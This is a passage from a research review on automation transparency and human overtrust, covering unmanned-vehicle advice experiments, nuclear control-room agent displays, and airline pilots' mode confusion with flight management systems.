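c = −½[z(0.91) + z(0.27)] = −½[1.34 − 0.61] ≈ −0.36

Tatasciore and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each student and then averaged them. Mean d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18, and mean c fell from −0.23 to −0.40. With either calculation, students became better at telling right plans from wrong ones and more biased towards accepting.

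### Does the shift in bias show more overtrust?

The students accepted 7 wrong plans per 100 missions with the sparser display and 6.75 with the fuller one, so the fuller display did not increase overtrust, if overtrust is measured by acceptance of wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues still warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice, citing the shift in c.

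The value of c changed because it depends on both acceptance rates. When H rises and F stays the same, c must become more negative. In terms of the two bell curves, the curve for right plans moved further from the curve for wrong plans, and the midpoint between them shifted too. The students' cut-off stayed where it was relative to the wrong plans, so it was now further to the accepting side of the midpoint.

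If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the students should have set their bias at the cut-off that gives the most correct decisions, which is −0.68 for the sparser display and −0.56 for the fuller one. They were more reluctant to accept plans than this with both displays, though the fuller display brought them closer to the best value. Using the best cut-off with the fuller display would have meant accepting about a third of the wrong plans, more than the students did.

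The verdict changes if accepting a wrong plan does more harm than rejecting a right one. Suppose it does R times as much harm. If p is the share of advice that is right (0.75 here), the best cut-off is:

c = ln[R(1 − p)/p]/d′

Setting c to the students' actual values and solving for R shows that they behaved as if a wrong acceptance were about 2.1 times as bad as a wrong rejection with the sparser display, and about 1.5 times as bad with the fuller one. If a wrong acceptance were five times as bad in some military use, the students would have been too ready to accept with either display, and the fuller one would have made them even readier.

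With their better discrimination (a d′ of 1.95), students could have kept accepting 85% of right plans while cutting their acceptance of wrong plans from 28% to 18%, or 4.5 per 100 missions. Instead, almost all of the gain went into accepting more right plans. The better reason to be disappointed with the fuller display is that it gave students a means of resisting wrong advice and, on average, they didn't use it for that.

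That argument assumes that the bell curves describe how students judged the plans, and they may not. Students may have checked some plans carefully and accepted others with little scrutiny, rather than judging every plan against one cut-off. The fuller display marked the better vehicle with labels and green outlines, which made a right plan quick to confirm. When the plan was wrong, those marks were often on the wrong vehicle, and the only sign of an error could be a missing symbol. A student who read the bars without looking back at the map would see apparent support for the wrong answer. This would explain why only the hit rate rose, but the experiment didn't record where the students looked.

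Some wrong acceptances also had nothing to do with trust. In 20 practice missions without an adviser, the students chose wrongly about 17% of the time. The 27% or 28% rate at which they accepted wrong plans is perhaps ten percentage points higher. The comparison is crude because practice came first and students may have improved, but it suggests that a good part of the "misuse" in this task was faulty arithmetic that happened to agree with the adviser.

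The adviser improved students' accuracy little over the same baseline. Students with the sparser display made the right choice on 82% of missions, no better than they had done alone, although they decided about two seconds faster. The adviser by itself was right 75% of the time. Students with the fuller display were right on 86.5% of missions, somewhat better than either they or the adviser had done alone.

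### Labels that state the adviser's confidence

The other 67 students saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers accurately told them that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. In each 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

The students used the labels. They rejected 74% of wrong plans when the adviser was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted fewer right plans under the lower label, 87% against 91%. The labels changed which missions students were more cautious about but had no overall effect on accuracy. In every 100 missions, students accepted about 5.2 of the 20 wrong plans with the lower label and 1.8 of the five with the higher label. The total of seven was the same as for students who saw the sparser display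 without labels.

Judged by the number of correct decisions, the students were about as sceptical as they should have been of the doubtful recommendations and more sceptical than necessary of the confident ones. By that measure, the drop from 74% to 64% wasn't overtrust in a confident machine, although it looks like it. For recommendations that are right 90% of the time, the best cut-off at the students' level of sensitivity is about −1.2, and theirs was −0.53. For recommendations that are right 60% of the time, the best cut-off is −0.22, and theirs was −0.23.

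Confidence labels are dangerous when they are wrong. An adviser without access to an important fact may give a bad plan a high-confidence label, and the students were less likely to reject bad plans with the higher label. The fuller display did not significantly reduce this effect. Correct rejections fell from 75% under the lower label to 67% under the higher with the fuller display, and from 74% to 62% with the sparser one.

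In an earlier experiment with a more encouraging result, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for decisions about ice building up on the aircraft in flight. Some pilots saw a graph of the aid's current confidence, and others knew only how reliable it was overall. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the pilots with the graph were less prone to follow wrong advice, though some managed this by rejecting every low-confidence recommendation, including the right ones.

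How well that rule works depends on how often low-confidence advice is wrong. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot who always rejected low-confidence advice would be correct on three-quarters of those decisions. For the Australian students, accepting all the highly confident plans and rejecting the rest would have produced 65 correct decisions per 100, ten fewer than accepting every plan. When a person has no other evidence and both mistakes are equally harmful, a low-confidence label is a reason to reject advice only if the advice is more likely wrong than right. A label of 60% is only a reason to look for more evidence, which helps only if there is useful evidence to find.

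Other experiments suggest, on balance, that confidence displays do not help. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether images contained more blue or orange dots, and found that they used an aid no better when it stated its certainty, whether as a rating, a ratio or a percentage. Wiczorek and Manzey, however, found benefits from alarms with a middle setting between "ok" and "too high". Their participants had a second task at the same time, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people depend more on such cues when they have less time to check for themselves.

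Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, compared two kinds of transparency in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. People followed the aid's advice more and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of a situation it took into account. Confidence estimates beside each recommendation brought no benefit. People can perform better by following an imperfect but generally useful aid more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes, so the first result is limited evidence about overtrust.

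### Other experiments on unmanned vehicles

The US Army researchers had reported good results from a related task before the Australian group took it up. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people commanded a mixed team of unmanned vehicles with help from a planning agent. More transparency made them more accurate in accepting and rejecting its plans and raised their trust, without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Stowers and colleagues (2020) also found that people used the agent more accurately when it was more transparent.

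Both experiments come closer than the convoy experiments to testing a forecast because they included statements of uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in an unknown way. Such a note describes doubt about one of the agent's inputs but, unlike the confidence labels, doesn't give the probability that the final plan is right.

Showing uncertainty had mixed effects on how people felt about the agent. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), adding it to the interface did not raise trust further. As with the convoy, people's preferences did not match what helped them in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface based on the SAT model. When the interface showed uncertainty, usability appeared to fall, but people's performance and their reliance on key parts of the interface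 increased.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) summarizes two of the Army's projects, one on planning vehicle missions and the other on a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. It describes performance as improving consistently as agents became more transparent. The RoboLeader results, from the same laboratory, do not fit this description. In Experiment 1, performance was worse with the most informative display than with the middle one, and in Experiment 2 it was no better than with the other displays.

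In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues on managing several unmanned vehicles, transparency had the opposite effect. With more transparency, participants were more inclined to accept the adviser's recommendations, rejected fewer wrong ones, and became worse at telling right ones from wrong. The last two results are evidence of increased overtrust, which a shift in c alone would not be. The task was similar, and no one has established why the results differed. Tatasciore and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that people do not always process a detailed display well enough to check the advice.

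### Reliability, stakes and time

If people check less when an adviser is usually right, a fuller report should help least when the adviser is most reliable. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, with 193 participants and an adviser that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. One display gave the adviser's final scores for each vehicle, and a fuller one also showed how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose between the plans and judge whether the adviser's information was accurate, so checking was an explicit part of the task.

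With the less detailed display, people accepted fewer correct plans from the unreliable adviser than from the reliable one. The fuller display eliminated this disuse, but part of the gain may come from the scoring. The researchers counted a hit only if the participant also judged the information correctly, which must have been easier with the calculations in view.

The pattern was different for wrong plans. People with the fuller display rejected 76% of them when the adviser was unreliable and 65% when it was reliable. With the reliable adviser, people with the less detailed display did about as well, rejecting 67%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with a reliable adviser looked at the display less closely, as the *automation conundrum* would predict. The evidence for this is modest, since the interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant for correct rejections.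 At most 12 of the 120 missions with the reliable adviser could have had a wrong plan, so each person's rejection rate with that adviser was based on very few decisions.

Reported trust was higher for the reliable adviser (3.14 out of 5) than for the unreliable one (2.30), and the display made no difference to it. People seem to have learned from experience how good the adviser was, but in about a third of the cases that mattered, they lacked the ability or the inclination to see that the particular plan was wrong.

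Raising the stakes had a clearer effect than explaining the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used financial incentives to make some decisions riskier. Participants could check the adviser with a calculator, but each use cost them money. On high-risk decisions, they checked more often, rejected more wrong advice and reported a higher workload. The simple model of checking predicts more checks when the stakes are higher, since a larger loss (L) makes a check worth its cost (k).

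In the same experiment, transparency reduced checking without making decisions more accurate. It also removed the extra time that people spent on high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it is one if the display gave people what they would otherwise have used the calculator to find. But the display could also have reassured people into skipping checks. The first explanation seems better for this task because accuracy didn't suffer. However, if the display resembled the group's later ones, it accurately showed the adviser's reasoning, and with a less accurate display, skipping checks might have led to more errors.

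In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found that time pressure made people use the advice less well and that fuller displays did not offset this harm. A 2023 experiment in which participants also had another task to do had a similar result. Operators outside the laboratory can expect plenty of time pressure and competing tasks.

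### Letting people choose, and telling them to be careful

People might read a fuller report more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The adviser was right 80% of the time. In one set of missions, the students could choose the sparser or the fuller display for each mission. The fuller display was available at once and did not clutter the screen.

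Students chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twenty-one of the 88 students in the second experiment never opened it, and 12 always did. In the first experiment, students tended to choose it for missions they had rated more difficult, so the choices were not careless. But having the choice didn't improve their accuracy compared with either fixed display.

Raising the stakes had no statistically significant effect in this experiment. Students chose the fuller display on 40% of missions when they stood to lose more of their bonus and on 37% when they stood to lose less. Loft and colleagues used similar incentives and found that people checked more when the stakes were higher. The two results are compatible if people treat a calculator as a way to test the adviser but treat the adviser's own display as just more output from the adviser, though nobody has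 tested that explanation.

These experiments also repeated the comparison of fixed displays. In the first, the fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 92% and moved c from −0.30 to −0.48, while correct rejections fell slightly but not significantly. In the second, hits rose and correct rejections did not change. The fuller display did not significantly improve overall sensitivity in either experiment. Students did discriminate better with it in the last block of the second experiment, after more practice, so the benefit may take time to learn. The group's pooled analysis of six experiments again found higher acceptance of right plans and no change in acceptance of wrong ones.

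*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested the most direct remedy. When a student's trust in the adviser was miscalibrated, a message told the student to take more time and check the display carefully. The fuller display again improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload. The message did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of the fuller display. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions, even though students here received the instruction when they needed it.

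## Full-scale simulators with nuclear crews and airline pilots

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or other volunteers, working alone on simplified tasks they had just learned. A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole control room, with a computer model of the plant driving the instruments, and a full-mission flight simulator does the same for a cockpit and its aircraft. Licensed operators and airline pilots can do their ordinary jobs in these simulators, following their usual procedures and dividing their attention among many duties.

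Full-scale simulator studies with nuclear crews and airline pilots are scarce and small, because experts are hard to recruit and each run takes a long time. The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Nine were military, two came from civil aviation and one from nuclear power.

A small sample can reveal a common mistake but not a modest difference between two displays. If 16 of 20 pilots make a mistake, the true rate among similar pilots is probably between about 58% and 92%, and even 58% would be worrying. But if 16 of 20 pilots make the mistake with one display and 12 of 20 with another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

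These studies also rarely produce hit rates and correct rejection rates, because nuclear crews accept or reject too few recommendations in a session. Researchers instead plant events in a scenario and record whether participants notice them, how well they respond, and what they understand. People can miss a planted event without over-relying on the automation, so these measures are less directly linked to overtrust than those in the vehicle experiments.

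### Nuclear control rooms

The main nuclear evidence comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator.

Two of the experiments concerned the automation of individual parts of a plant. *Interlocks* block actions that would be dangerous in the current conditions. *Controllers* regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. *Limitations* and *protections* keep values within operating and safety limits. *Automatic programs* switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

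Devices like these can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank starts to leak, for example, and a controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady, an operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall. A display of how the controller is adjusting the valve would reveal the problem earlier. In both experiments, crews appeared to perform better when the displays made this kind of automation visible.

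In the remaining experiment, a software agent took over the crew's procedures and ran the plant while dedicated screens showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not reappear.

The agent was almost certainly the one Jamieson described to a Norwegian industry forum (proceedings in Johnsen, 2011, *Visualisering og grensesnitt*). It was designed to bring a cold reactor up to 50% power. One screen showed the start-up procedure divided into sectors, and another showed the agent's status, current step and planned activities. If a problem arose, such as a fault in the steam that seals the turbine, the agent paused and held the plant steady until the operator solved the problem and pressed "Continue".

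Overall task performance was the same with and without the agent, but operators were worse at detecting problems with it. The displays raised operators' trust, and most operators liked the design. They said it gave a good overview and helped them predict what the agent would do. But they were unsure how to proceed when the agent had paused, and they wanted more control over it.

Critics of transparency fear this combination of rising trust and worse detection. However, the loss of detection came from a comparison between having the agent and not having it, so the automation may have caused it rather than the displays. The displays might even have reduced the loss. The experiment does establish that good displays, which the crews appreciated, were not enough to produce the benefit seen with component-level automation.

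In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) later searched data from the same 2009 experiment for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing. During each run, an expert had pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to be out of the loop. The researchers combined these marks with measures of situation awareness and performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. Experts judged that operators were in the loop in 127 of the suspicious cases and probably out of it in 17. After analysing the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had expected had not occurred.

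That conclusion seems to conflict with the earlier report of worse detection, but both could be true if crews noticed somewhat fewer deviations and still rarely lost track of the plant altogether. The experiment is also hard to interpret because it varied several things besides transparency, including how many reactor units each crew handled and how complex the scenarios were.

### Why the agent's displays did not help

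Skraaning and Jamieson conclude from the three experiments only that designers should be cautious about extending transparency from components to agents. The experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a few explanations are plausible.

A component display shows what the automation is doing to particular valves and pumps, so operators also learn about the plant from it. The agent's screens mainly showed progress through a procedure, and a procedure can stay on schedule while a pump slowly fails. Separate screens also take attention away from the plant. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues advise designers to consider putting transparency information in the displays operators already use.

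Jamieson's slides suggest another explanation, based on two views of automation. In the first, automation is a machine whose workings people can't see, and designers should make them visible. In the second, it is a team-mate that works in isolation, and designers should let people direct it. The Halden agent's screens made its workings much more visible, but the operators complained about control and about what to do during a pause. In Christoffersen and Woods's terms, the agent was observable but not directable enough.

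Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, caution against treating transparency as mainly a way to manage trust. Trust has many sources unrelated to how much a system discloses, and disclosure is meant to do more than adjust trust. They also consider hiding some automation from operators. If a device can really be relied on to fail safely, hiding it would leave operators more attention for everything else.

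A study of *ecological displays* supports the idea that operators need a good view of the plant itself. An ecological display shows the physical relationships that govern a process, such as the balance between water entering and leaving a tank. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested these displays with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, and the results suggested a marked advantage. The displays give operators independent evidence for checking the automation, though they don't explain it. With a display of inflow and outflow, an operator could find the leaking tank without a report from the controller.

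Independent evidence is most valuable when the automation lacks the crucial fact. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes new experiments on such failures at Halden, using a simulator of a small modular reactor. In an example scenario, the automation has no information about a fault in the plant and keeps working towards its goal, and its actions hide the fault from the operator. An accurate display of the automation's plan would probably not reveal the fault, as with the outdated hazard warnings in the convoy task. The experiments test operators one at a time, and one of their aims is to find out what would help.

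### Does more automation make professionals worse at handling failures?

Designers hope that transparency will ease Endsley's automation conundrum, in which more automation, and more reliable automation, leaves operators less aware of critical information and less able to take over when needed. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for signs of the conundrum in two 2002 Halden experiments on automated procedures and did not find the expected pattern.

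In one of the two experiments, automating more of the procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on how people handled failures, on situation awareness or on workload. The participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked individually, and they didn't have to use the computerised procedures. The other experiment had mixed results, which also didn't match the theory.

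A null result from a small experiment is weak evidence that a problem doesn't exist, and Jamieson and Skraaning list some weaknesses of their own work. But professionals may have protective habits that students in a laboratory lack, such as cross-checking with colleagues. If so, transparency would help less in a control room than the laboratory results suggest, and experiments there would need larger samples to detect any benefit.

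Ships are a newer setting for this research. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment examined how the system's transparency affected their situation awareness, workload and performance, but a navigator can understand such a system's plan and still accept it too readily.

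### What pilots know about the flight management system

Researchers who studied airline pilots started from a different worry, that pilots might not know what their automation was doing. Most of their studies examined existing cockpits rather than comparing more and less transparent displays.

The *flight management system* is a set of computers that can fly an airliner through most of a flight. Pilots can use a keypad to enter a whole route for the system to follow, or a separate panel to set an immediate target, such as a heading or an altitude. They can change altitude in at least five ways. Short text labels on the main flight display, called *mode annunciations*, show which modes are active.

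Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown with this automation, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer in the back introduced events and took notes. The researchers did not record video because getting pilots and their unions to agree would have been too difficult.

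Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern, but the results were very different in less common situations.

| Situation or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out a necessary step, disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the main mode labels during the takeoff roll | 5 expected both, 12 expected one, 3 expected neither |
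| State the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three methods; 14 suggested at least one that would not work |
| Start an automatic approach | 8 engaged the approach mode without first lowering the selected altitude, so the aircraft did not descend |

The aborted takeoff shows how a gap in knowledge could become dangerous. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the throttles towards takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they will move forward again while the pilot is trying to stop. The pilots in the study described the procedure rather than carrying it out, and some said afterwards that they would have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt this, since a pilot who doesn't expect the throttles to advance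 has no reason to hold them.

Another event tested whether pilots would notice the loss of the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, during the final descent. The main display signalled the failure by removing the glideslope symbol and the guidance bars. Missing symbols attract little attention, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Only about half could say what the loss would mean for the aircraft's behaviour.

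Sarter and Woods blame gaps in pilots' understanding and weak feedback, as they do in their account of automation surprises. The two causes reinforce each other, because a pilot who gets little feedback has few chances to discover a misunderstanding. Some pilots had been unaware of their gaps, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Three others could explain the autothrottle's behaviour but hadn't used that knowledge when they described how to abort the takeoff, so teaching more facts would not have been enough.

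Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots who forgot were treating the system like a human colleague, who would know to aim for a new target. But on many of the harder questions, the experienced pilots did no better than the trainees.

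The same researchers later ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, which had more advanced automation. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, but pilots now had more opportunities to intervene late or not at all when the system did something undesirable, possibly because it did more on its own and its parts affected one another more. Harm could follow if a pilot who had lost track of the mode simply did nothing, whereas with older automation the pilot usually had to press something first.

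### How a mode changes indirectly

Many surprises come from *indirect mode changes*, in which the automation enters a mode that nobody explicitly selected. Sarter and Woods describe one on the A320 that involves a mode called *open descent*. With invented altitudes, the sequence goes as follows:

1. The aircraft is descending towards a selected altitude of 4,000 feet and using engine power to control its speed.
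2. At 4,200 feet, within 200 feet of the target, the automation enters an altitude acquisition mode and prepares to level off.
3. Air traffic control clears the aircraft to 3,000 feet, and the pilot turns the altitude knob to the new value.
4. Because the automation is in altitude acquisition, turning the knob also activates open descent.
5. The engines go to idle. The automation now controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and it ignores any altitude restrictions that the pilots have programmed into the route.

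If the pilot had turned the knob at 4,300 feet, the new altitude would not have activated open descent. The same action with the same intention has a different result because of a transition that the automation made by itself a moment earlier. According to Sarter and Woods, this sequence contributed to a fatal crash at Bangalore, where the crew recognised the problem only ten seconds before impact.

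In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain in writing why properly working automation had done something unexpected. In one scenario, an aircraft is climbing and has begun to capture its target altitude when the pilot enters a new, lower one. The aircraft keeps climbing without leveling off because the automation doesn't respond to the new setting in capture mode. Of the 89 pilots who received this scenario, 49% gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave no acceptable ones.

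Those pilots had time to think and already knew that something odd had happened, whereas in flight they would also have had to notice it. Capture begins at a height that varies with the aircraft's speed and rate of climb, so pilots can't learn a fixed number to watch for. Flight hours, rank and years of flying did not predict how well pilots explained the scenarios. They did best when the automation had the same difficulty a human pilot would have, such as turning too late to line up with a runway, and worst when the explanation depended on calculations hidden inside the flight management computer.

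### Why pilots can miss or misunderstand a correct label

In each of these cases, the aircraft may well display the correct mode. The label is a few letters near the edge of the main flight display, usually in the pilot's peripheral vision, where people read text badly. Pilots therefore have to look at it deliberately, and they do so mostly when they expect a change. This habit is efficient for changes they have commanded but fails for indirect ones, which they don't know to look for.

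A pilot who does look at the labels still has to work out what they imply, even though each one is accurate. For example, a Boeing 777 pilot who wants to know whether the automation is controlling the aircraft's speed starts with the autothrottle label. If it reads "SPD", the autothrottle is controlling speed. If it reads "HOLD" or "THR", the autothrottle is engaged but isn't controlling speed, so the pilot must check the label for pitch, the angle of the nose. Only some pitch modes control speed. If the label shows one of them, the pilot must also check a separate field to see whether the autopilot is on.

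Operators can misread numbers in the same way. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots used one window to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle, depending on the mode. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost identical, though a small label showed which mode was active. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree path loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to set that angle but was in vertical-speed mode would descend about four times as fast as intended.

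### Tracking pilots' eyes

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that recorded where pilots looked. Twenty pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. At the time, all of them flew only that aircraft. After the flight, they took a test of how well they understood the automation.

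The researchers wanted to know whether pilots lose track of modes because they look in the wrong places or because they don't know what to expect. The scenario included the loss of the glideslope and ordinary complications, such as a change of runway and instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed route. At three other points, the researchers artificially changed a mode label, twice for the pitch mode and once for the autothrottle. A pilot who read the labels and compared them with the aircraft's behaviour could have spotted the mismatch.

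The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at indications of how the automation was set. They often failed to verify that a mode they had selected was active, and often failed to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label but didn't think through its consequences for the aircraft. The evidence suggested that, as suspected, the displays made the automation's state hard to see and pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the more complex modes.

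The artificial changes demand close attention, but they are a slightly unfair test of safety because the aircraft kept flying correctly under a false label. A pilot who watched speed and altitude was watching what mattered most at that moment. Missing an indirect mode change is more serious because the label is then the earliest sign of what the aircraft is about to do.

Where operators look is also an imperfect measure of what they know. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* notes that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can be aware of information they haven't looked at. A pilot may learn of a mode change from a colleague or from the feel of the aircraft. Consistent with this, eye tracking in another simulator study showed that two-pilot crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the mode labels.

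Pilots' use of the mode label is sobering for layered reporting. The label is already a state report, accurate and always on view, yet professionals trained on the aircraft often didn't read it. When they did, they had to supply the reasons and the forecast from memory.

### Trying to fix the problem

The simplest remedy would be fewer modes. Sarter and Woods recommend this but accept that customers want different features and that different conditions call for different methods. Mauro and colleagues are more pessimistic, and argue that the automation has to be complex because its environment is complex and changing.

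Better training is the quickest option, because a new display reaches pilots only as airlines replace or modify their aircraft. Mumaw found that courses for pilots moving to highly automated aircraft concentrated on how to operate the system and neglected why it behaves as it does and when to use each mode. Mauro and colleagues propose teaching what each mode controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it will do on reaching or missing that target. Pilots would then know from memory roughly what a layered report would show them. Sarter and Woods's finding about the autothrottle suggests that pilots would need to practise applying this knowledge in realistic situations, especially rare ones.

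Designers could also signal mode changes through sound or touch, which would reach pilots who are looking elsewhere. But professional pilots who discussed the use of speech or other sounds for this purpose, after trying a new cockpit display, strongly opposed it. The system could also block actions that don't make sense in the current mode. Sarter and Woods point out that this works only if each intention has one legitimate action or the system can infer what the pilot intends. In the open descent example, turning the knob was a reasonable action.

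Those pilots had tried a modified version of the Boeing 777's display. It kept the usual labels but drew a green border around each quantity that the automation was controlling. A pilot could tell whether the automation was controlling speed just by checking for a border around the speed. The borders also put mode information where pilots already look.

Twelve qualified pilots and eight aerospace professionals tried the standard and modified displays in five simulated scenarios. With the borders, their looks were shorter and they reported a lower workload. Pupil size, another possible sign of workload, did not change significantly. The published results don't include the number of mode changes participants missed. Participants were also told to call out every change, so they were expecting changes, unlike a pilot surprised by an indirect one. The shorter looks probably mean that the modified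 display was easier to read, but they don't show that it would prevent surprises.

Sarter and Woods suggested going further, with a display that traces what the automation has done and predicts what it will do in its current mode. They warned that the display would have to account for future events. In the open descent example, until the pilot turned the knob, a forecast based on the current settings would have shown the aircraft levelling off at 4,000 feet. To prevent the surprise, the display would have needed to show beforehand what turning the knob would do. Otherwise it could only have helped the pilot recover afterward, by drawing a steep path below the programmed restrictions. That path might be harder to overlook than a new label.

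The Halden agent's screens displayed its planned activities, so they provide an indirect test of such forecasts. Operators found the screens helpful for prediction, but the crews showed no gain in overall performance. However, the screens showed the agent's next steps in a procedure, whereas a cockpit display could show the aircraft's predicted path, which pilots can compare with the terrain and their clearance.

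## Pilot surveys, incident reports and accident investigations

Pilot surveys, incident reports and accident investigations cover events that arose on real flights rather than events staged in a simulator, so they can show that pilots lose track of their automation in service, and how it happens. They can't show how often a display prevents trouble, because a pilot who reads a mode label and quickly makes a correction has nothing to report.

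Suppose the automation makes 1,000 unexpected mode changes. Pilots read and understand the label in 990 of them, miss it in the other ten, and report only those ten. Every report would describe a case where the label failed, although it worked 99% of the time. Crash records for partly automated cars are biased in the same way.

Woods and Sarter compare the evidence to a funnel. Simulations expose many breakdowns between crews and automation. Similar breakdowns happen occasionally in service, mostly without consequences, and a few contribute to accidents. The funnel narrows because pilots usually have the expertise to keep a breakdown from leading to an accident, and because a breakdown becomes dangerous only when it coincides with other problems, such as fatigue or poor crew coordination. An accident report therefore describes an unusual case in detail.

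### What pilots remember

Most early research on automation surprises concerned the first generation of airliners with computerised displays. Sarter and Woods collected accounts of surprises from Airbus A320 pilots, and asked how they monitored the automation, to find out whether a more autonomous aircraft caused similar difficulties. These accounts can show what kinds of surprise occur, but not how often.

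For *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Pilots averaged about three surprises a year. Nine in ten surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one surprise in the survey caused damage. At these rates, a pilot would have a reportable surprise about once every three years.

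De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same answers to compare two explanations. In the first, Parasuraman and Manzey's model of individual cognition, overtrust leads operators to pay less attention and lose awareness of the situation. In the second, a *sensemaking* model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, pilots fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, then look for a new understanding. De Boer and Dekker drew three contrasting predictions from the models.

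| | Individual-cognition model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | Falls considerably | Need not fall | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a large fall |
| Who or what reveals the problem | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot 89%, an alert 7%, a colleague 5% |
| Main cause | Overtrust and poor situation awareness | Gaps in knowledge of the automation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong input, 19% a lack of knowledge |

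De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking model fits on all three points, but the survey is a weak test of them. A pilot who exclaims "What is it doing now?" has already noticed something odd, so the survey question favoured surprises that pilots found for themselves and missed mode changes they never noticed. The answers about trust are also hard to interpret. The typical respondent had flown 7,500 hours and had probably met many surprises before, so one more might not change their opinion of the automation, whether or not that opinion was too favourable.

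The findings about causes depend on how one interprets "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker treat this answer as a sign that the pilot misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft systems rarely break. That is plausible, but the pilots did not say they had misunderstood it. The paper's figures of 12% for overtrust and 8% for poor situation awareness are shares of the 315 reasons that pilots ticked. As shares of the 180 surprises, they are 21% and 14%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is a share of surprises, as the figure for malfunctions is, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

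*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* reports a similar frequency from a June 2021 survey of 145 pilots, who averaged 2.01 mode confusions a year, with a margin of error of 0.40. A third of the pilots reported none in the previous year. Pilots chose from ranges such as "1 to 3", and taking the midpoint of each range reproduces the published average. One pilot reported more than 20 confusions but also described them as rare. Without that answer, the average would be about 1.9. The researchers recruited partly through an association of Gol airline pilots, and 81% of respondents flew the Boeing 737, so the results mostly describe one family of aircraft.

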